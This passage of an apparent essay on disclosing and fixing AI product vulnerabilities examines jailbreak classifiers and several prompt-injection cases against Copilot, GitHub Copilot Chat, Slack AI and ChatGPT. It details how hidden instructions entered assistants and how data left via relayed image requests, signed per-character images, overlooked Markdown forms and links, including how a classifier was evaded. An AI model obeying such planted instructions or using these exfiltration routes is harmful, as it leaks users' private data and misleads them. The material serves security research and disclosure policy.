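The comparison describes exact matching well but is less fair to a classifier, which can block texts that nobody has reported. It is also in tension with his case for publishing. A malware hash helps defenders without giving attackers the program, but the hash of a prompt would help defenders only with exact matching, which he considers close to useless. To give customers the "visceral examples" he wants them to see, researchers would have to publish prompts, or at least demonstrations, and attackers could adapt these.

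Barton-Cooper and Gleave are more hopeful about filters. They replied to Google that a few examples can be enough to block a whole class of attacks, and they say companies can usually implement a fix once they learn of a jailbreak. They were writing about jailbreaks rather than prompt injection, which explains some of the disagreement. Peng and colleagues point out that responding quickly to new attacks works best when each success does little damage, because the vendor then has time to react. This is true of some jailbreaks, such as those where an attacker needs a long series of answers to get anything useful. With the email assistant, one leaked password-reset code may be enough to take over an account. A filter that stops 99% of attempts could therefore be adequate against those jailbreaks but not for the email assistant.

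### Can a few examples block a whole class?

Peng and colleagues tested this in 2024 with six published jailbreaking techniques and three language models, GPT-4o and two smaller open ones. They placed a classifier in front of each model to check incoming prompts. They then gave each of five defences a few successful examples of every technique, and had another language model write 1,000 imitations per technique for the defences to learn from.

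The tests used harmful requests that had not appeared in the examples. One set of tests used each attack technique in the same form as in the examples. The other used an altered form, to represent attackers who modify a method after the vendor responds.

Retraining the classifier worked best. With one example of each technique, it cut the attack success rate by an average of 99.6% on the familiar form and 93.6% on the altered form. These figures measure the drop in success after the change, so they are not directly comparable with Anthropic's "over 99%", which appears to be the share of attempts that the new classifier blocks. Pattern rules reduced success more than fifteenfold on the familiar form, but they lost much more of their effect on the altered form than retraining did.

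Much of the improvement came from the imitations. When the researchers retrained the classifier on the examples alone, 12% of attacks still succeeded across the two sets of tests, compared with about 1.3% with the full number of imitations. Using a more capable model to write the imitations also helped, though less consistently. So "a few examples" accurately describes what the finder has to supply, but the vendor has to do much more than add them to a list.

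All five defences refused more harmless requests than the original system. The increase was smallest for the retrained classifier, whose threshold the researchers had set to keep refusals at their earlier level. They took the harmless requests for training and testing from the same collection of ChatGPT conversations, and they acknowledge that this probably made the result look better. A vendor whose customers ask different kinds of questions might see more refusals. Anthropic helped fund this work, and its experience with Fable 5 suggests that the extra refusals can be noticeable when the blocked behaviour closely resembles ordinary work.

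This is good evidence against the claim that every filter stops only the reported prompt. It is weaker evidence about determined attackers, because the researchers chose the altered forms in advance and nobody studied the retrained classifier, found its weak points and tried again. Peng and colleagues say that attackers who learn how the defence works may be able to design new attacks around it, and leave this to further research. They also note that people had publicly broken many earlier defences within hours of release.

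### Results from 2026

CNAS reports that by January 2026, one of Anthropic's defences had withstood 198,000 attempts over more than 1,700 hours without a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across many different harmful requests. The testers did find narrower jailbreaks. In February, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) developed a stronger method of attack. Two months later, AISI found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours of starting to test the model.

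AISI developed a jailbreak for single exchanges with Fable 5 within hours and extended it to longer tasks within days, according to CNAS, which cites Anthropic's documentation for the model. But Anthropic said on 30 June that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for the model, so AISI's was presumably narrower.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models, all made by combining simple, already public techniques. This partly counts against their own optimism and supports Bargury's prediction that another prompt will turn up. It also suggests that vendors differ a good deal in how well their safeguards hold.

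These figures show how quickly skilled people can find a new way past existing safeguards, but a disclosure dispute depends on how long a filter trained on one reported technique keeps blocking someone who is adapting that technique. The closest evidence is the experiment from Waterloo, Zhejiang and KTH, in which a model trained on thousands of attacks still failed against methods that were new to it. A team that needs six hours to find a universal jailbreak from scratch would probably not need much longer to revise one that used to work, but this is an inference.

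CNAS thinks no classifier can be perfect, because each one learns the line between harmful and harmless from a limited set of examples. It also thinks vendors can make successful attacks much harder, and the January result supports this. A classifier trained on the report and many imitations is therefore a much better safeguard, for a researcher deciding whether to publish, than a filter that blocks only the exact prompt. It will probably stop people who copy the published prompt or change it modestly. The researcher has much less reason to rely on it against a skilled attacker, and a detailed account of the technique could still help that attacker get through.

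## Is a flaw fixed when the model can still be manipulated but the damage is blocked?

A filter is meant to stop an attack before the model acts on it. A vendor can also limit the damage from attacks that get past its filters. Microsoft treats prompt injection as inevitable in its guidance for developers and recommends designing systems to contain it. If the containment works, the reported theft stops, but attackers can still manipulate the model.

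### An attack as a chain

The theft of the password-reset code from the email assistant took three steps. A stranger's text entered the model's input, the model followed the instructions in it, and the app sent the code out by loading a picture. Each step depended on the one before, so the vendor could have prevented the theft by keeping strangers' mail from the model, getting the model to ignore such instructions, or stopping the app from loading outside pictures.

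Any one of these changes would stop the reported attack. Blocking the pictures is usually the easiest. A vendor that does so can truthfully report that the attack no longer works, even though the assistant still obeys the white paragraph.

Blocking one exfiltration path may leave others open. *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks* (Microsoft, 2025) lists several besides images. A hidden instruction can make the assistant show a link with the user's data in its address, which leaks the data if the user clicks, or use a tool to write the data somewhere public. If the attacker can see whether the assistant has used a tool, the instruction can also leak data one bit at a time by making the assistant use the tool or not use it.

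Some attacks work without sending data out. An assistant that can send email might send phishing links to the user's colleagues, and one that can run commands might run commands supplied by the attacker.

### Fixed rules and measures that lower the odds

Microsoft separates probabilistic defences, which make an attack less likely to succeed, from deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack will fail whatever the model does.

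Microsoft's probabilistic defences include Prompt Shields, a safety classifier that detects injected instructions, and Spotlighting, which marks outside text so the model can tell it from the user's request. The developer can put random markers around the text, insert a special character between all the words or encode the whole passage, and then instruct the model not to obey marked text. This helps, but the model still has to process the outside text and may follow instructions in it.

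The deterministic defences are fixed rules in ordinary software. Access controls can keep certain files away from the assistant, and the product can refuse to display images or links that point to untrusted addresses. Microsoft prefers such rules where they are possible, but says that detecting prompt injection deterministically is still an open research problem. It is also studying how fixed rules could prevent injection in particular kinds of system. In the products it sells now, the fixed rules it describes mostly limit what a successful injection can do.

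Microsoft also relies on the user's consent for some actions. For instance, Copilot in Outlook can draft an email, but the user has to send it. This requirement is a fixed rule, but how well it protects the user depends on whether they read the draft.

### How EchoLeak got past fixed rules

*Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) describes an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's mail, files and chats. Ravia's team at Aim Labs, the research department of the security firm Aim Security, only had to send an employee an email. When the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot retrieved the email and followed the instructions in it. To make retrieval more likely, the team repeated the instructions under many headings, such as staff leave and new employees.

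Microsoft had a classifier meant to catch such emails, but the team got past it by addressing the instructions to the human recipient and never mentioning an AI.

The next obstacle was a rule that removed outside links from Copilot's answers. Copilot writes links in Markdown, a notation for formatting text, which allows a link's address to appear either directly after the link text or on a separate line. Microsoft's code recognised only the first form. Putting the address on a separate line also worked for images, which a browser loads without waiting for a click.

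Finally, Copilot's web page had a content security policy, a list of the addresses the browser may load images from. The attacker's server was not on the list, so the browser would not contact it. But the list included Microsoft Teams, and the researchers found a Teams address that would fetch any address given to it. The browser sent the request containing the stolen data to Teams, which passed it on to the attacker's server.

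The rules about links and images failed because one of the approved addresses relayed the data, even though the browser never loaded an image from an unapproved one. An attacker who finds a gap like this can use it every time the model cooperates, until the vendor closes it. A fixed rule is therefore a strong guarantee only for the cases it covers.

According to Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* (2025), Microsoft received the report in January 2025, made the first repairs in April and completed the server-side fix in May. Aim Labs published on 11 June. Reddy and Gujral add that Microsoft now strips images and links in the overlooked notation from incoming outside content. This removes ready-made links, but an email could still tell the model in words how to write one. Microsoft also reportedly gave customers options to keep outside messages away from Copilot in some contexts. Those options address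 how the text gets in, but they make the assistant less useful.

### SearchLeak and its unnamed repair

A year later, Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) described another way to steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot, this time through its Enterprise Search page. Varonis, a data security company, found three weaknesses:

- Copilot treated part of a web address as a prompt. The address of the search page has a field called "q" for the user's search terms, and Copilot followed any instructions it found there. An attacker could write the instructions into a genuine Microsoft link and wait for the victim to click it.
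- A safeguard ran too late. Microsoft wrapped Copilot's finished answers in a code block, so that the browser would show any image command as plain text. But the browser displayed the answer while Copilot was still writing it, and had already requested the image by the time the wrapping was in place.
- An approved address relayed requests. The content security policy allowed images from Bing, Microsoft's search engine. Bing's image search fetches a picture from whatever address the request contains, including the attacker's.

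In the demonstration, Copilot found an email and sent its subject line to the attacker's server by putting it in the image address. Many services put security codes in subject lines, so even this small leak could be enough to take over an account.

The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* reports that Microsoft rated the flaw critical, although it scored 6.5 out of 10 on CVSS, the industry's usual severity scale, because the victim has to click.

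According to Varonis, "Each link in the chain is necessary", so closing any one of the three would have stopped SearchLeak. In the entry for CVE-2026-42824, the flaw's number in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, Microsoft (2026) wrote on 4 June that the flaw had "already been fully mitigated" and that customers did not need to do anything. Varonis wrote only that Microsoft had patched it. Neither statement identifies which weakness the server-side change closed, so Microsoft may have closed one of them or all three. Microsoft's wording is standard, since it used the same sentences for another Copilot flaw, CVE-2026-24301.

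The one clue to what Microsoft repaired is weak. The Next Web reports that Microsoft classified SearchLeak as a failure to neutralise special elements in a command, which describes the injected instructions better than the Bing relay. But the classification describes the flaw rather than the repair, so Microsoft could have fixed something else.

### Which links recurred

Varonis' *Reprompt* (2026) describes an earlier attack through the "q" field, on Copilot Personal, the consumer version. One click on a link also started the attacker's prompt, but the data left by a different route. The prompt instructed Copilot to open a web address on the attacker's server, with the user's details included in the address. A safeguard removed private data from such addresses, but only on the first request. The researchers told Copilot to do everything twice, and the second request went out with the data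 intact. The attacker's server could then reply with further instructions, each based on the data it had just received.

Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) describes a third attack with the same combination, again on Copilot Personal. The attack starts with a prompt in the "q" field and ends with Copilot opening the attacker's address.

| Attack | How the instructions got in | How the data got out |
|---|---|---|
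| EchoLeak (June 2025) | An email that Copilot retrieved | An image request relayed by Teams |
| Reprompt (January 2026) | The "q" field of a link | Copilot's own web fetching |
| SearchLeak (June 2026) | The "q" field of a link | An image request relayed by Bing |
| CoSnitch (August 2026) | The "q" field, with a second field that ran the prompt | Copilot's own web fetching |

SearchLeak thus combined Reprompt's entry route with the kind of exit route used in EchoLeak. The exit route is particularly awkward for Microsoft because Bing was already on the list of approved addresses that Ravia published in 2025. The list had fewer than thirty distinct entries, so once Microsoft knew that Teams could relay a request, it could have checked the others for services that did the same.

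In July 2025, after the EchoLeak fix, Microsoft wrote that it looks beyond each reported issue to protect against "the general class of issues, including variants". As evidence, it cited its response to the researcher Johann Rehberger's report about data leaking through images, after which it also blocked leaks through some untrusted links. SearchLeak suggests that Microsoft missed at least one close variant. Outsiders never hear about the variants Microsoft finds and closes, so SearchLeak alone is weak evidence of how often Microsoft misses one.

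The recurrence of the "q" field does not prove that the Reprompt patch failed. Varonis said in January that Reprompt did not affect enterprise customers, and later wrote that it was surprised to find the technique working in Enterprise Search. It doesn't say when it first tried the technique there, so this may have been before the patch. Varonis reported CoSnitch in December 2025, a month before Microsoft patched Reprompt, but Microsoft did not release patches for CoSnitch until August 2026.

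The two Copilot Personal attacks also ran their prompts differently. In Reprompt, the "q" field was enough to run a prompt, but in CoSnitch it only filled in the prompt box, and the attacker needed an undocumented field called "autorun" to run it. Microsoft may have stopped "q" from running prompts by itself and overlooked that it could be combined with "autorun", but Varonis doesn't explain the difference.

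The researchers' reports on EchoLeak, Reprompt and SearchLeak support the claim that attackers could reuse an entry route, or a type of route for getting data out, after a vendor had learned of it from an earlier report. They do not support The Next Web's broader conclusion that each attack got past protections that the previous fix should have put in place. Reprompt involved a different product and did not use the image-list weakness that EchoLeak exploited.

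### GitHub turns off images

A vendor can also remove the feature that let the data out. GitHub, the code-hosting service owned by Microsoft, did this after a researcher found a way in June 2025 to steal private source code through its assistant, Copilot Chat. Legit Security's *CamoLeak* describes the attack.

The attacker proposed a change to someone's code and put instructions in the description as a hidden comment, which GitHub lets users write. When another user asked Copilot Chat about the proposal, the assistant read the comment and followed the instructions. Copilot Chat had the same access as that user, including to private code.

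GitHub already allowed the browser to load images only from GitHub's own addresses, and outside images had to pass through a proxy called Camo. Camo fetched an image only if GitHub had signed its address in advance, so an attacker could not have Copilot put a secret into a new address. The researcher got GitHub to sign a separate address for every letter and symbol, then asked Copilot to spell out the secret as a row of invisible images. The browser requested the images in order, Camo fetched them because every address had a valid signature, and his server recorded the letters.

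GitHub responded by turning off all images in Copilot Chat, and reported the flaw fixed as of 14 August. When researchers showed earlier that the assistant could leak code from VS Code, a code editor, GitHub blocked only images from untrusted domains, as Willison described in *GitHub Copilot Chat* in June 2024. CamoLeak worked on GitHub's website, so it did not undo that fix, but it shows how an attacker can get around a rule that trusts some addresses. With all images off, GitHub no longer has to decide which addresses to trust.

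Turning off images did not stop two other attacks in the report. The researcher had also made Copilot show a link that leaked private data when the user clicked it, and recommend a malicious software package. SecurityWeek's *GitHub Copilot Chat Flaw Leaked Data From Private Repositories* likewise lists control over Copilot's answers separately from the data leak. Legit Security mentions no other change by GitHub. Whether the announced change fixed the flaw therefore depends on whether the flaw was silent theft through images, which GitHub removed, or a stranger's ability to control what Copilot told a programmer, which remained.

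### If no harm follows, is there still a flaw?

Microsoft would say that no vulnerability remains once the damage is blocked. People give a model text so that it will influence the output, so influence alone cannot be a fault. Microsoft counts a prompt injection as a vulnerability only when it has a security impact, such as stolen data or an action the user did not intend. It compares blocking the damage to protections in ordinary software that stop attackers from exploiting memory errors that programmers have missed.

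One practical reason to accept this view is that vendors could never close a report of prompt injection if a fix required a model that nobody could manipulate. Customers then couldn't use the label "not fixed" to tell which products leak data. Blocking the damage also seems to have protected customers so far. Microsoft said that EchoLeak affected no customers and that it had no evidence of anyone exploiting SearchLeak, and Varonis saw no evidence of attacks using CoSnitch.

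But the comparison with memory errors helps Microsoft less than it seems to, because vendors normally repair a reported memory error and keep the general protections as a second barrier. If a vendor blocks an exfiltration path but leaves the model open to manipulation, the block may be the only reliable barrier.

Microsoft's view also works only if all the harm is recognised. In a post about "Summarize with AI" buttons that manipulate assistants, Microsoft imagines a finance chief who clicks one on a blog. Weeks later, the assistant strongly recommends a particular cloud supplier, and the company commits millions to a contract. No data leaves the company, so blocking images and links would not prevent the harm.

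CoSnitch demonstrated this kind of harm. Varonis hid instructions in a web page, and when a user asked Copilot to summarise the page, Copilot saved the instructions to its permanent memory. In one test, the saved text led Copilot to describe a known vulnerability as posing no risk. Such instructions remain until the user deletes them, so a vendor that prevented new ones would still have to remove those already saved. Otherwise, affected users would remain exposed after the fix.

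Researchers also object that an attacker can use whatever the vendor leaves open in the next attack. In EchoLeak, Ravia and his colleagues kept the same way in while they tried different ways to get data out. They began with a link that the user had to click, then tried an image. When the browser blocked the image, they routed it through SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing service, which worked only if the user accepted an invitation. Then they found the Teams address, which needed no action from the user. A vendor that had blocked only the clickable link would have stopped a real attack but left three-quarters of this work usable.

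This objection is weaker when the vendor has removed a whole type of exit than when it has blocked a single address. An open entry route is dangerous only if the attacker can find an exit or a harmful action, and specialists needed considerable effort to find the ones described here. Turning off all images, as GitHub did, makes that search much harder than removing one address from a list.

### How much can the researcher publish?

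A vendor that considers a flaw fixed once the damage is blocked has little reason to object when the researcher publishes the entire attack, including the parts that still work. Objecting would concede that those parts matter, when the vendor has already said that they are not a vulnerability. Project Zero reasoned similarly under its older rules, when it published reports of flaws that a vendor had declined to fix.

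If the surviving part of the flaw can be used in another attack, then by the researcher's argument the flaw is only partly fixed and the countdown to disclosure should continue. But a detailed description of that part would help attackers, which is a reason to withhold some details even after the deadline. Waiting for a complete repair is not a realistic alternative, since customers might then never learn about a risk that affects how they use the product.

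Eleven days after Microsoft's entry for SearchLeak appeared, Varonis published nearly everything about the attack, including the prompt, the link format and the Bing address that relayed the data. If Microsoft closed the Bing relay, publishing that address did little harm, but if it closed only the "q" field, attackers learned a working way to get data out that they could combine with another way to get a prompt in. Readers cannot tell from the post which fix Microsoft made, though Varonis may know.

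The safer course is to publish full details of whatever the vendor has closed and describe the rest only in general terms. Customers would learn, for example, that Copilot still follows instructions in outside text, but the researcher would not publish an address that relays stolen data. To do this, the researcher has to know which part the vendor changed, which is clear from GitHub's decision to turn off images but not from the phrase "fully mitigated".

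## Does an unannounced server change or a new model version close a report?

"Fully mitigated" is vague, but the researcher at least learns from it that the vendor has changed something. Vendors also change hosted products without announcing it, so a researcher may retest a reported attack and find that it no longer works. The vendor may have fixed the flaw or changed something else that happened to block the attack. A flaw that Microsoft fixed in 2025 raised this problem for the researcher and a different one for customers, whose records might have been wrong without their knowing.

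### The gap in Copilot's audit log

Microsoft 365 gives organisations an audit log of who opened which files. When Copilot opens a file to answer an employee's question, the log should show it. On 4 July 2025, Zack Korman of Pistachio, a security-training company, was testing a feature that relied on the log when he noticed that sometimes it didn't. He gives his account in Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*.

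Korman found that he could also cause the gap on purpose by asking Copilot to summarise a file without linking to it. Copilot gave him the summary, but the log did not show the file. An employee about to join a competitor could have read confidential documents this way without the log showing it. The gap could also appear by accident, which is how Korman first came across it.

Korman reported the flaw to Microsoft immediately. On 7 July, Microsoft changed the report's status to "reproducing", meaning it was trying to repeat what he had seen. When Korman returned on 10 July to collect more evidence, Copilot was behaving differently. Under Microsoft's published process, a report should move to "develop" when work on a fix begins, but his had not. He worried that Microsoft had changed the product because of his report and would now tell him that it could not reproduce the flaw. When he asked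 what was happening, Microsoft changed the status to "develop" without explanation, and he concluded that "The statuses aren't real."

His fear did not come true. On 2 August, Microsoft told him it would release a full fix on 17 August and that he could publish from the 18th, 45 days after his report. But it is still unclear what happened on 10 July. heise online's *AI assistant* (2025) says that Microsoft had apparently already rolled out a fix without announcing it. If so, that fix was presumably incomplete, because Microsoft scheduled a full one for more than five weeks later. Korman doesn't describe exactly how Copilot's behaviour had changed.

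At least one outsider retested the final fix. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) describes a single prompt asking Copilot to summarise a document without linking to it or listing it as a reference. The log now gave details of the files that Copilot had read. This suggests that the reported trick no longer worked, but one prompt is thin evidence for a log that Korman had found unreliable even in ordinary use.

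### Why Microsoft issued no CVE

Korman asked when Microsoft would issue a CVE number for the flaw. Microsoft answered that it issues CVEs when customers have to act to stay protected, and that it would push this change to Copilot automatically.

That had been Microsoft's policy some years earlier. Microsoft said in *Anatomy of a Cloud Service Security Update* (2022) that it assigned CVEs to cloud flaws when it wanted customers or the industry to act. *Toward greater transparency* (2024) changed this policy by promising CVEs for critical flaws in Microsoft's cloud services whether or not customers needed to act. When Korman sent Microsoft a link to the newer policy, the company told him that it had rated the flaw "important" rather than "critical", so the promise did not apply. He had not known until then that the flaw had a rating.

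Korman accepts that this second answer fits the policy, but he thinks the policy is wrong. In its 2024 post, Microsoft quotes the CVE programme's rules, which recommend publishing a flaw if it could cause significant harm or if it "requires action or risk assessment" by anyone besides the vendor. A company whose access records may be incomplete has a risk to assess, even though it has nothing to install. Microsoft's threshold depends on severity alone, so it can exclude a flaw that the rules would include. But the rules use the word "should", which leaves Microsoft some discretion.

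Even if Microsoft thinks notices about flaws it has already repaired waste customers' time, it could have published one here and labeled it so that customers could filter it out. It took that approach in 2024, when it acknowledged that not everyone wants to read such notices.

Microsoft has continued to publish notices for critical flaws. Security Point Break (2026) reports a series of cloud advisories in May 2026, all marked as needing no customer action, including one for an Azure DevOps flaw with the maximum severity score of 10. SearchLeak received its CVE in June. Customers can at least learn from such notices that a flaw existed. But Microsoft told Korman on a call on 14 August that it had no plans to disclose the audit-log flaw. The closest thing that flaw has to a CVE entry is the OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* (2025), a page in its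 AI incident monitor that relies on press coverage.

### What customers could not recover

The fix made new log entries more reliable but did not correct old ones. A customer reading the log for June 2025 could not tell whether a file was missing because nobody had opened it or because of the flaw. Microsoft also did not say when the problem had begun. According to heise online, Michael Bargury had shown the same gap at the Black Hat security conference in August 2024, so it may have affected a year or more of records. Korman learned of Bargury's demonstration only later and says that Microsoft had still not fixed the flaw.

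Some evidence may survive. According to Office 365 for IT Pros, only the file's name was missing, not the whole log entry. If that is right, an administrator could look for Copilot entries that name no file, although a question that needed no file would presumably leave a similar entry. Microsoft 365 also keeps records of Copilot conversations in users' mailboxes, and searching these might turn up requests for a summary without a link. But the article notes that Microsoft seems to have changed these records too. They now list the files Copilot consulted, and older ones may not.

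An administrator would have to know about the flaw before trying any of this. Korman notes that companies covered by HIPAA, the US health privacy law, may rely on the log to meet their legal duties, and that the log is used as evidence in lawsuits. A disclosure would have helped these companies and litigants most by giving the dates when the log was unreliable, which only Microsoft could supply. It was reasonable to let Korman publish once the flaw was fixed, but the fix did not justify telling customers nothing, because their problem was with records made before it.

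### What "cannot reproduce" may mean

Korman had good reason to worry about hearing that Microsoft could not reproduce the flaw, because a vendor can truthfully say this in several different situations.

The vendor may fix a flaw before its engineers test the report. They will then see nothing wrong and may close the report as mistaken. The researcher loses the credit and any bounty, and can no longer demonstrate the flaw to anyone else. Korman had a smaller version of this problem when he could not show readers the accidental gap he had first noticed, because Copilot had cut that exchange from his chat history.

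A change made for another reason may also have interfered with the attack. In July 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced that Copilot Chat would be able to search more types of file, and it had revised the timetable by early August. Nothing links that change to Korman's flaw, but Microsoft was altering how the product handled files in the same weeks, so a researcher could not safely assume that new behaviour was a response to a report.

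The vendor and the researcher may also be using different versions, because large companies often release a change to some users or devices before others. Windows Report's *What's New in Microsoft 365 Copilot (August 2026)* describes an image feature that was available on the web, Windows and macOS, with phones to follow in October. If Microsoft released a fix in the same order, the attack would fail in a browser while still working on a phone. An engineer or researcher who tested only in the browser would be unable to reproduce the attack and might wrongly conclude that everyone was safe.

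Finally, an attack may fail even though the vendor has changed nothing. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) explains why a language model can answer the same request differently. At each step, the model calculates how likely every possible next token (a word or part of a word) is, and the software normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. The probabilities also shift slightly, because the servers process each request together with other users' requests and may send a repeated request to different hardware. An attack that works half the time will fail three times in a row on one occasion in eight.

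If the vendor has fixed the flaw, it should say so and agree on a publication date. If an accidental change blocked the attack, the attack may work again later, and if a fix has only been partly rolled out, some customers are still exposed. A vendor that replies "cannot reproduce" should therefore say when and where it tested, and whether it had changed the relevant part of the product since the report.

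### Two repairs that outsiders could only infer

Adversa AI's *Zero-click Grok data theft* (2026), published in August, describes a technique that the security company's researchers used to steal data through Grok, xAI's assistant, and to make Google's Gemini give answers that its safeguards normally block. They reported the Grok attack to xAI on 3 June. xAI acknowledged the report but gave no details or timetable, and the attack still worked on 19 August.

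Adversa AI did not report the Gemini attack to Google, whose disclosure programme excludes jailbreaks, but the attack's success rate still fell sharply between June and August. The attack kept working at the company that Adversa AI had notified. The researchers write that new filters, a new model version or both could have caused the fall, and that they cannot tell which. They say the flaw is not fully closed, but they don't publish the success rates, so readers can't judge the size of the fall.

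Google may have noticed similar attacks in its own monitoring or heard about them from someone else. It may also have improved Gemini's safeguards without this technique in mind. If Adversa AI had sent Google a report in June, the later decline would have looked like a response to it. The case shows why an improvement that follows a report shouldn't be taken as evidence that the vendor acted on the report.

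Slack announced a repair in 2024, so there was less doubt about whether the company had acted, but it was hard to tell what it had done. In *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI*, PromptArmor described an attack on Slack's assistant, which searches a company's messages to answer questions. The attacker, who had to belong to the same Slack workspace, posted instructions in a public channel. When a colleague later asked the assistant for a password-like key kept in a private channel, it found those instructions and replied with a fake error message containing a link. Clicking the link sent the key to the attacker.

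PromptArmor, a security company, reported this on 14 August. According to SC Media, Slack replied on 19 August that there was insufficient evidence of a vulnerability, explaining that everyone in a workspace is meant to be able to search public channels. PromptArmor published the next day. On 21 August, Slack (2024) announced that it had deployed a patch on the 20th "to address the reported issue".

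The notice does not name PromptArmor, and SC Media got no direct answer when it asked whether the patch was for PromptArmor's flaw. The patch very probably was, because the notice mentions a researcher's blog post about Slack AI published the same day as PromptArmor's. Slack also did not say what it had changed, which is a more serious omission. It could have blocked links that contain private data, or stopped the assistant from combining public and private messages in one answer. Only the second change would also have prevented the plain phishing link that PromptArmor had got the assistant to show in a private channel.

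In ITPro's *Hackers could dupe Slack's AI features to expose private channel messages* (2024), a spokesperson made the stronger claim that the patch would "ensure that malicious actors cannot exploit" the issue, but also didn't specify what the issue included. On the day of PromptArmor's report, Slack also announced that the assistant could now read uploaded files. PromptArmor had finished testing by then, but thought it highly likely that instructions hidden in a PDF would work too. SC Media asked about this and received no reply. Anyone who retested the attack after 20 August was therefore testing a product with both the patch and a new feature that attackers could probably exploit.

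### Rapid7's rule on silent patches

Rapid7, a security company that often reports flaws to other vendors, normally publishes the details of a flaw about 60 days after its first report, according to its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure (CVD) Policy*. If it learns that the vendor has already made an update generally available, "including silent patches" (fixes released without an announcement), it aims to publish the details within 24 hours.

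Rapid7 used this rule in March 2024 against JetBrains, which makes TeamCity, a tool for building and testing software. The dispute concerned the version customers run on their own servers. Synack's *Rapid7 vs JetBrains* recounts that JetBrains released a corrected version without telling Rapid7, whose researcher had found the two flaws. Rapid7 published further details within hours of JetBrains' announcement. Computer Weekly reports that JetBrains did not deny proposing what Rapid7 would call a silent patch, but said it was following its own policy and wanted to give customers time to upgrade.

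When customers have to install a patch themselves, quick publication warns them to do so before attackers work out the flaw from the patch. That reason for publishing quickly largely doesn't apply to a hosted product.

Rapid7's policy has a separate category for cloud and hosted flaws, which follows the default policy except for two changes. Rapid7 does not reserve a CVE number, and if the vendor resolves the flaw within 60 days, Rapid7 "will assess the value of a public disclosure". This is most naturally read to mean that Rapid7 may publish after a silent fix to a hosted product but has not promised to, since a promise to publish within 24 hours is hard to reconcile with assessing whether to publish at all. Read literally, however, the policy still applies the 24-hour rule to hosted products, because that rule is not on the list of changes. When announcing an earlier revision of the policy,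 Rapid7 (2022) explained that a fix to a hosted service "tends to mean that's the end of it", but made an exception for cases where customers could search their logs for signs of an earlier attack.

The Copilot flaw fits the spirit of that exception, although the logs were themselves what had gone wrong.

Korman's case also shows the danger of applying a 24-hour rule to a hosted product. If he had treated the change on 10 July as a silent patch and published on the 11th, anyone reading his post could have used the trick for another five weeks if the change was only partial. A researcher who notices a change in a hosted product's behavior should therefore ask the vendor about it before treating it as a fix.

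The rule also binds only Rapid7. A researcher who has accepted Anthropic's bounty terms would still need Anthropic's written confirmation before publishing, no matter how many times the attack had failed.

### When the vendor replaces the model

Vendors replace their models every few months, which gives them a convenient reason to close old reports. A vendor could argue that the researcher attacked a model that most customers no longer use. Whether this argument holds depends on which part of the product contained the flaw.

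In November 2025, *HackedGPT*, from the security company Tenable, described seven weaknesses in ChatGPT. Tenable had done most of the work on GPT-4o, but OpenAI released GPT-5 before publication, so the researchers retested some of their attacks on the new model.

Tenable's researchers had found that ChatGPT uses a separate model to read web pages, which OpenAI calls SearchGPT and which has no access to the user's saved memories or earlier conversation. An attacker who plants instructions on a web page can manipulate SearchGPT but should have nothing to steal. The researchers got around this by having SearchGPT end its answer with further instructions, which ChatGPT read as part of the conversation and followed. They then sent data out through Bing links, which OpenAI's link checker always allowed even when they redirected to another site.

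Tenable combined the weaknesses into four complete attacks:

- A comment on a blog made ChatGPT add a phishing link to its summary of the post.
- Another comment made it leak private information through images.
- A page that ChatGPT found while searching the web manipulated its answer to an innocent question.
- Instructions saved in the user's memories made it leak data in every later conversation.

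Tenable demonstrates the first three on GPT-5, but the memory attack only on GPT-4o. Its report opens by calling the vulnerabilities "present in the latest GPT-5 model" without qualification. The closing statement that "several" were still valid is closer to what Tenable demonstrates. Tenable doesn't report how often any attack worked on either model, so the attacks may have succeeded less often on GPT-5 than on GPT-4o.

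Much of this unsurprisingly survived the new model, because some of the weaknesses were in the ordinary software around it. The link checker trusted Bing, the website hid certain text from the user, and ChatGPT automatically ran any prompt contained in a link to its site. A better model would change none of these. If Tenable is right about SearchGPT, replacing GPT-4o may not have replaced the model that read the attacker's page first. A new model version is therefore a poor reason to close a report about the surrounding software. It is a better reason when the flaw was in the model's own behaviour, as with many jailbreaks, but somebody still has to repeat the attack.

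When Tenable published, GPT-4o was also still available to users who preferred it. If OpenAI had stopped an attack only in GPT-5, those users would still have been exposed. Tenable says it worked with OpenAI to fix "some" of the vulnerabilities, but it does not specify which ones or for which model in its account of OpenAI's response. A statement that a flaw is fixed should cover every affected model that customers can still use.

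A vendor may also route a request to a model that the user did not choose. Requests blocked on Fable 5 go to Opus 4.8, and the user is notified, but Chauvin and colleagues warn that some providers might switch to a lighter model when demand is high, or choose a version based on the type of request, without telling users. A researcher could then attack one model in June and unknowingly run the retest on another in August.

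### Accidental fixes and flaws that return

An update can affect an attack that the update's developers never considered. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) further trained a small Llama model from Meta on computer code, then asked it to continue passages from Wikipedia. The training had changed its answers enough for a statistical test to detect. They concluded that the effects of such training are difficult to confine to one subject.

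They did not test attacks, so this is only indirect evidence. But if training on code changes how a model writes about a bank, it could plausibly also change how the model responds to a hidden instruction. The attack might stop working, or work more often. The next update could then reverse the effect, because nobody at the vendor would know there was anything to preserve.

Safeguards outside the model can disappear in the same way. Chauvin and colleagues mention three incidents in 2025 in which somebody changed the system prompt of Grok on the social network X. xAI blamed rogue employees for two and a faulty update for the third. If a vendor blocks an attack by adding a sentence to the system prompt, a faulty update that removes the sentence will bring the attack back, even though the model is the same.

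Software companies guard against returning bugs by keeping a test for each one and running it on every new version. An AI vendor could do the same with reported attacks, repeating each one enough times to account for varying answers. A vendor that fixes a flaw by accident can't test for its return until it learns of the attack, so a report is still useful if the attack stops working before the vendor replies.

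### Detecting a changed model from outside

Companies that sell access to models through an API, which lets other programs send requests, often offer versions that are supposed to stay the same. Customers cannot check this directly, so researchers have developed statistical tests that compare a model's answers at two different times.

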